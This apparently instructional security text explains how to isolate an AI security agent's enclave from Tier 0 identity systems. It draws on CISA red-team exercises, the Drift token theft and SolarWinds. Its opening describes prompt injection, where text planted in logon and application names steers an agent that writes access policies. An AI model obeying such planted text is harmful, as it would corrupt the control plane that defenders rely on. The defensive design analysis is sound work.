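Prompt injection is a reason not to let an agent that reviews logons and applications also write policies. The agent may read names and descriptions that outsiders chose, and text planted there could influence the policies it writes and so affect the control plane. Under the clean source principle, the agent's model and instructions must then be as trustworthy as the control plane itself, but a customer can check very little of either.

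A report-only policy limits immediate harm because it blocks nobody until an administrator switches it on. But human approval is no more reliable here than for the action broker, and a policy that appears to close a gap could still leave an attacker's account uncovered through a badly chosen exception.

The benefit Microsoft claims comes mostly from finding gaps, which needs only read access. The example company therefore keeps the agent's suggestions but stops it from creating policies. An administrator checks each gap the agent reports against the current settings and writes any new policy by hand.

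## Credential reuse and lateral movement around the boundary

An attacker can get into Tier 0 by another route even when the one-way link works perfectly. The example company's domain controllers have to answer logon requests from 4,000 ordinary machines, so an intruder who has taken over the agent enclave may need only access to one of those machines and a password that works on a domain controller.

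In 2023 a CISA red team simulated a foreign state's attack on a US federal agency. The team took over an entire enclave of Unix servers but could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no Windows credentials. After obtaining some by a different route, the team showed that it could cross between the two networks undetected.

### Forms of credential reuse

The simplest mistake is to log on to an enclave server with a Tier 0 account, perhaps to correct the server's clock. An intruder who controls the server can then capture the credential. The federal agency had partly guarded against this by giving different groups of administrators separate jump servers, the machines they log on to before connecting to others. But domain administrators occasionally used the same jump server as the server administrators. CISA's team took over that machine, captured a domain administrator's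 session and used it to get into a domain controller.

The countermeasure is to use a separate account for each tier and configure Windows to refuse logons from the wrong account. Microsoft's guidance is to deny Tier 0 accounts five kinds of logon on lower-tier machines: at the keyboard, through Remote Desktop, over the network, as a service and as a batch job. The guidance covers all five because a scheduled job that runs under a domain administrator's account can also leave a credential on the machine. Windows authentication policies, which Microsoft also lists, can restrict an account to chosen machines. Microsoft now intends this guidance only for isolated installations of Active Directory, but the settings also work elsewhere.

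Programs log on with service accounts. The log collector in Tier 0 and the receiving proxy in the enclave do related jobs, so an installer might give both the same service account. An intruder who took over the proxy could then log on to the collector over the ordinary network. At the federal agency, a security scanner used one account to log on to every server in the Unix enclave, and that account's password gave the red team unrestricted control of them all. On the Windows side, an account with control of the agency's monitoring software was also a domain administrator. The team found its password, unchanged for more than eight years, in a file left by a former employee.

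The company gives each collector its own account, valid on only one side of the boundary, and uses software to change the passwords regularly. This protects only the accounts that the software covers. The agency had an identity management system that blocked some of the team's usual techniques, but nobody had enrolled the monitoring account in it.

Each Windows machine also has local accounts, whose passwords it checks without contacting a domain controller. A company that sets up its machines from one master copy can easily end up with the same local administrator password on all of them. CISA and the US Coast Guard searched one organisation's network for intruders and found none, but they did find local administrator credentials shared across many workstations (CISA, 2025). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. CISA, Coast Guard Issue Wake-Up Call for Critical Infrastructure*, the passwords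 were stored in plain text in scripts, and anyone who could open one of the scripts could have moved freely between the workstations.

Windows can give each machine a random local administrator password and store it in the directory. The company has to control who can read these passwords, and only Tier 0 administrators should have access to those for the 40 machines. The company also blocks remote logons by local administrator accounts, which the organisation in CISA's search had not restricted.

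An agent's own credentials are usually tokens. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and then rely on that decision. In their example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component of a customer-support agent, uses the stored decision to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The example company's action broker checks every request, and the agent's token for the broker expires after ten minutes. An intruder who stays on the agent's server can keep obtaining new tokens, so the short lifetime mainly protects against someone who copies a token to use later. The broker also refuses any token that arrives from outside the enclave.

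### The Drift tokens, August 2025

In 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent to get into hundreds of companies' data. The agent, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies store records about their own clients. According to a client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used them from 8 to at least 18 August to export large volumes of records. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

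Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. Larsen and colleagues say the theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and none of the published accounts involves prompt injection.

If the attackers had the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. An access token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. But services often also issue a refresh token, which the holder can exchange for new access tokens over a much longer period, so a company that wants short-lived credentials has to limit the lifetime of both. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token on 20 August.

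Customers learned of the theft slowly. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published its warning on 26 August and widened it two days later to every service connected to Drift, because the attackers had also got into a very small number of Google email accounts. Narrow permissions limited the damage to email, since the tokens worked only on accounts that customers had connected to Drift and the attackers could not use them to read anyone else's mail in the same organisation.

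The example company's agent needs a similar token to write to the ticket queue. If that token could also read tickets, a thief could copy years of them, including any passwords that staff had pasted into them, so the company issues a token that can only create tickets.

The Salesforce records led the attackers to further credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that they searched the records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. An intruder in the agent enclave could also search the SIEM for credentials, then try them from an ordinary machine. The filter on the log collector removes most secrets before they cross the link, but it can miss those in unexpected places. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a 2024 report on a red-team exercise at a critical infrastructure organisation, describes what appeared to be plain-text passwords in the description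 fields of directory accounts, where every user could read them. The example company therefore leaves descriptions out of the list of privileged accounts it exports every 15 minutes.

Larsen and colleagues advise affected organisations to search their records for strings such as "password" and "key" and to revoke any secrets they find. The company runs this kind of search on the enclave's SIEM every night. When the search finds a password, the company deletes the record and changes the password, since someone may already have copied it.

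### Management systems shared across the boundary

A management system can connect two network segments even if a firewall blocks all direct traffic between them, because it has a connection to each. CISA reported in 2024 that, during an exercise, it took over a server running Ansible Tower, which configures other machines automatically. One key on that server gave access to six sensitive business systems in six separate network ranges. The defenders noticed someone using the key at unusual times, but in a real attack they would have had to shut down the server, which would have significantly disrupted the business.

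SCCM, Microsoft's product for installing software on Windows machines, gave the same red team a route to administrators' workstations. CISA reported on two more organisations in August 2026. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the agency now recommends treating SCCM and similar platforms as Tier 0.

Multifactor authentication can block some of these routes. In a 2022 test of a large organisation with several sites, CISA's team gained full control of every workstation connected to a device-management server (CISA, 2023). Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* reports that a multifactor authentication prompt then kept the team out of one of the sensitive systems it was targeting.

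The example company gives the enclave its own small update, backup and software-deployment servers and its own small virtualisation manager. Staff may be tempted to use the separate update, backup and deployment servers that already serve Tier 0, because the enclave has only six servers and the Tier 0 systems have spare capacity. But a backup server that fetches files from both sides has a two-way connection to each, so the enclave's replies travel into Tier 0. A shared update server would have to accept requests from the enclave. Anyone who took over a shared virtualisation manager could reconfigure the machines on either side.

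Remote-support tools are easy to miss because they appear to connect only outward. A vendor's program on the log collector might connect to the vendor's service over the internet and then let a technician control the machine. A firewall that allows outgoing connections would permit this, even though the technician's commands travel inward. The company bans these programs from the 40 machines. When the collector needs repair, the technician explains the steps by telephone and a Tier 0 administrator types them.

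Temporary connections cause trouble when people forget them. The red team in CISA's 2024 report first got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a web server remotely, that was probably left over from an outside tester's work. The organisation's defenders did not know it was there. In the example company, every temporary firewall rule and account has an owner and an expiry date, when software removes it automatically. The company also keeps a list of temporary cables, because someone has to unplug cables by hand.

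A trust between directories can also be a route around the boundary, because it lets accounts from one directory log on to systems in another. CISA's team used such trusts, together with weak passwords, to move from the federal agency into a partner organisation. If the enclave has its own directory, the company should not create a trust between it and the main directory.

### SolarWinds, 2020

The best-known attack through monitoring software is the SolarWinds compromise. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many large organisations used to monitor their servers and network equipment. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into SolarWinds' build system and added hidden code to Orion updates. SolarWinds signed and distributed the altered updates between March and June 2020, and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one.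 The attackers went further into the networks of a much smaller group, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Orion was useful to the attackers because it could connect to much of a customer's network and often stored credentials for the systems it monitored. In some networks, the attackers later stole the keys that sign logon tokens and used them to forge tokens for cloud services such as email.

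A one-way link would not have kept the hidden code out, because Tier 0 machines need updates, which have to travel inward by some route. Waiting a few weeks to install them would not have helped either, because the code went undiscovered until December. Long waits also leave known flaws open to attack. The federal agency in CISA's 2023 exercise left a web server unpatched for three months, and CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw as the red team.

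Blocking outgoing traffic would have helped much more, because the hidden code contacted the attackers' servers for instructions. CISA's acting director agreed in a 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden that blocking all outgoing internet connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the code. The example company's Tier 0 monitoring has no internet access, so similar code could run there but could not receive commands over the internet. It could still do harm its makers had programmed in advance.

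Such software also has less power in the example company because the domain controllers push their records to the collector, whereas Orion usually logged on to the systems it monitored or queried them.

### One path through the company

Suppose the example company installs its one-way link correctly but makes five mistakes elsewhere. The intruder from the 02:14 alert controls a workstation in the accounts department and wants to reach a domain controller:

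accounts workstation → analyst's workstation → SIEM server in the enclave → domain administrator's credential → domain controller

The accounts workstation and the analyst's workstation have the same local administrator password, so the intruder can move from one to the other. The analyst uses an account with administrative rights on the SIEM server, and the enclave's firewall lets the analyst's workstation open remote sessions on it. The intruder takes over one of these sessions and then the server.

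When the company set up that server, someone joined it to the main Windows domain, which required a temporary firewall rule allowing it to contact the domain controllers. Nobody removed the rule. Because the server belongs to the domain, a domain administrator was able to log on last week with a Tier 0 account to correct its clock. The administrator never logged off, and the intruder captures that account's credential. The domain controllers accept the account from any machine, so the intruder logs on to one of them.

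The link works normally throughout, with records crossing in sequence and every heartbeat arriving on time. The table shows what happens if the company corrects only one of the five mistakes.

| What the company changes | Where the path breaks | What the intruder could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| A unique local password on every machine | At the accounts workstation | Sending the analyst a malicious email |
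| Analysts get a search page and no administrative rights on the server | At the analyst's workstation | Exploiting a flaw in the SIEM |
| The server leaves the domain and the temporary rule goes | At the SIEM server, because Tier 0 accounts no longer work there | Looking for a Tier 0 password reused on a local account |
| The server refuses Tier 0 accounts | At the SIEM server, because no Tier 0 session exists to capture | Recording a password that an administrator types by mistake |
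| Domain controllers accept Tier 0 accounts only from the 15 privileged workstations | At the domain controller | Taking over a privileged workstation |

Deleting the temporary rule might not be enough. Windows can cache logons to let people work while disconnected, so the server might still accept an administrator who has used it before. The server also has to leave the domain. If the intruder may already have the credential, the administrator has to change the password and end any open sessions as well.

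The last change in the table is probably the most valuable because it works wherever the intruder captured the credential, including places the company has not thought of. CISA recommends the same restriction after finding no noticeable extra protection on the federal agency's Tier 0 systems. It adds that abnormal behaviour is easier to spot when only a few machines may connect.

The company still makes the other four changes because someone may relax the authentication policy during an emergency. Those changes also stop the intruder sooner. An intruder who is stopped only at the domain controller has already taken over the SIEM and can read everything Tier 0 has exported.

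### What government red teams have found

In 2023 NSA and CISA listed a lack of network segmentation and improper separation of user and administrator privileges among the ten most common misconfigurations in large organisations. CISA's published exercises show in more detail what goes wrong. The four below are those from the 2023 exercise at the federal agency onwards. In all four, the red team took control of the whole Windows domain.

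| Organisation | Where separation failed | What stopped or slowed the team |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Domain and server administrators shared a jump server | No Windows credentials in the Unix enclave |
| Critical infrastructure organisation, reported in 2024 | Internet-facing network had an open route to the internal one | No route found to the industrial equipment |
| Government services organisation, reported in 2026 | Any user could obtain a certificate in an administrator's name | Nothing that kept it from its targets |
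| Water operator, reported in 2026 | A deployment server held a powerful account's password in plain text | Analysts isolated the first machines within minutes |

Four organisations are too few to estimate a failure rate for companies in general. CISA also chooses which exercises to publish, and may prefer the most instructive ones. But it wrote in its 2024 report that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in most of its red-team work, so these four do not seem rare.

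*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the red team got initial access to both organisations, but only the water operator quickly shut it out. The operator's analysts isolated the three affected workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Its staff then deliberately ran the team's program on an internal machine so that the test could continue as if an attacker had got in. From there the team found the password and took over the domain. Fast analysts can evidently stop one intrusion without removing the routes that the next intruder could use.

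Segmentation held back the attack at one point. The team found a way from the operator's office network to a machine that led towards its industrial equipment, but that machine had no outgoing internet access, so the team's program could not run. Analysts then quarantined it.

Both organisations also left a gap in their cloud directories by not applying Conditional Access, Microsoft's logon rules, to programs as well as people. In both, CISA's red team used applications that had permission to read employees' email. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the team has never seen an organisation apply these rules to its programs. At the government services organisation, the team read the security staff's own email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. The example company therefore keeps the agent's reports out of email, since they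 would show an intruder which of its actions had raised suspicion.

### Checking the separation

The company first runs BloodHound, the path-mapping tool it used to define Tier 0, to look for any path from an enclave machine or account to one of the 40. It runs the tool again after every change to its directory or management tools, because one new permission can complete a path. Attackers can map the same paths. IntelFusions reports that CISA's team ran a version of BloodHound that it had modified to avoid detection.

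The map does not show every credential, because a password in a forgotten file creates a path that does not appear in any directory setting. In the exercise CISA reported in 2024, a shared drive held 61 private keys that the team could use and a file containing a valid password. The company therefore searches its shared drives and scripts as well as its SIEM.

Staff test the logon restrictions with a dedicated account that has the same restrictions as a domain administrator's but no administrative rights. If they used a real administrator's account, a missing restriction would leave a real credential on the machine. They try all five kinds of logon on each of the enclave's six servers, 30 attempts in all, and repeat them on a sample of ordinary machines. Windows should refuse every attempt. Staff also try the enclave's accounts against the domain controllers and the cloud directory, which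 should not recognise them.

Each refused attempt should also raise an alarm. In CISA's 2024 exercise, the team used a domain administrator's account to run programs on workstations and domain controllers, and the organisation reported no reaction. The team also added new accounts to the domain administrators' group. The organisation had an alert for this but had switched it off. The alert worked after staff switched it on and the team repeated the action.

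The example company runs its alarm for misused Tier 0 accounts on the log collector, inside Tier 0. The agent could detect the same misuse in its copy of the records, but an intruder who followed the path described above would control the SIEM server and could delete the alert.

In the traffic tests, which come next, a program on each of the six enclave servers tries to contact each of the 40 machines, 240 pairs in all, on every service those machines offer. All the attempts should fail. The program first contacts something it is allowed to reach, because a broken program would also report that every attempt failed. It then tries the 4,000 ordinary machines, any of which could serve as a stepping stone to the 40, and should reach only the few services that the enclave needs. CISA's team ran a similar test when it scanned several kinds of machine from a workstation. CISA notes that proper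 segmentation would have kept the scan from reaching them. The organisation did not report noticing the scan.

The link needs a physical check. A technician disconnects the fibre at the Tier 0 end and measures the light arriving from the enclave while the receiving computer tries to transmit. The meter should detect no light.

These tests check the network only on the day someone runs them, so the company also compares its firewall rules with an approved copy every day. At the federal agency, CISA's team added exceptions to a domain controller's firewall and later removed them, and the monitoring systems detected neither change. A daily comparison could miss an exception that lasts an hour, so the domain controllers also send a record of each rule change to the collector.

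Once a year, the company hires testers and gives them full control of the agent's server, as the water operator did with one of its own machines. They try to reach any of the 40 machines by any route. They may find combinations of small mistakes, such as the five in the path above, that the separate checks miss. Afterward, the company removes the testers' accounts, programs and firewall rules, and runs the traffic tests again.
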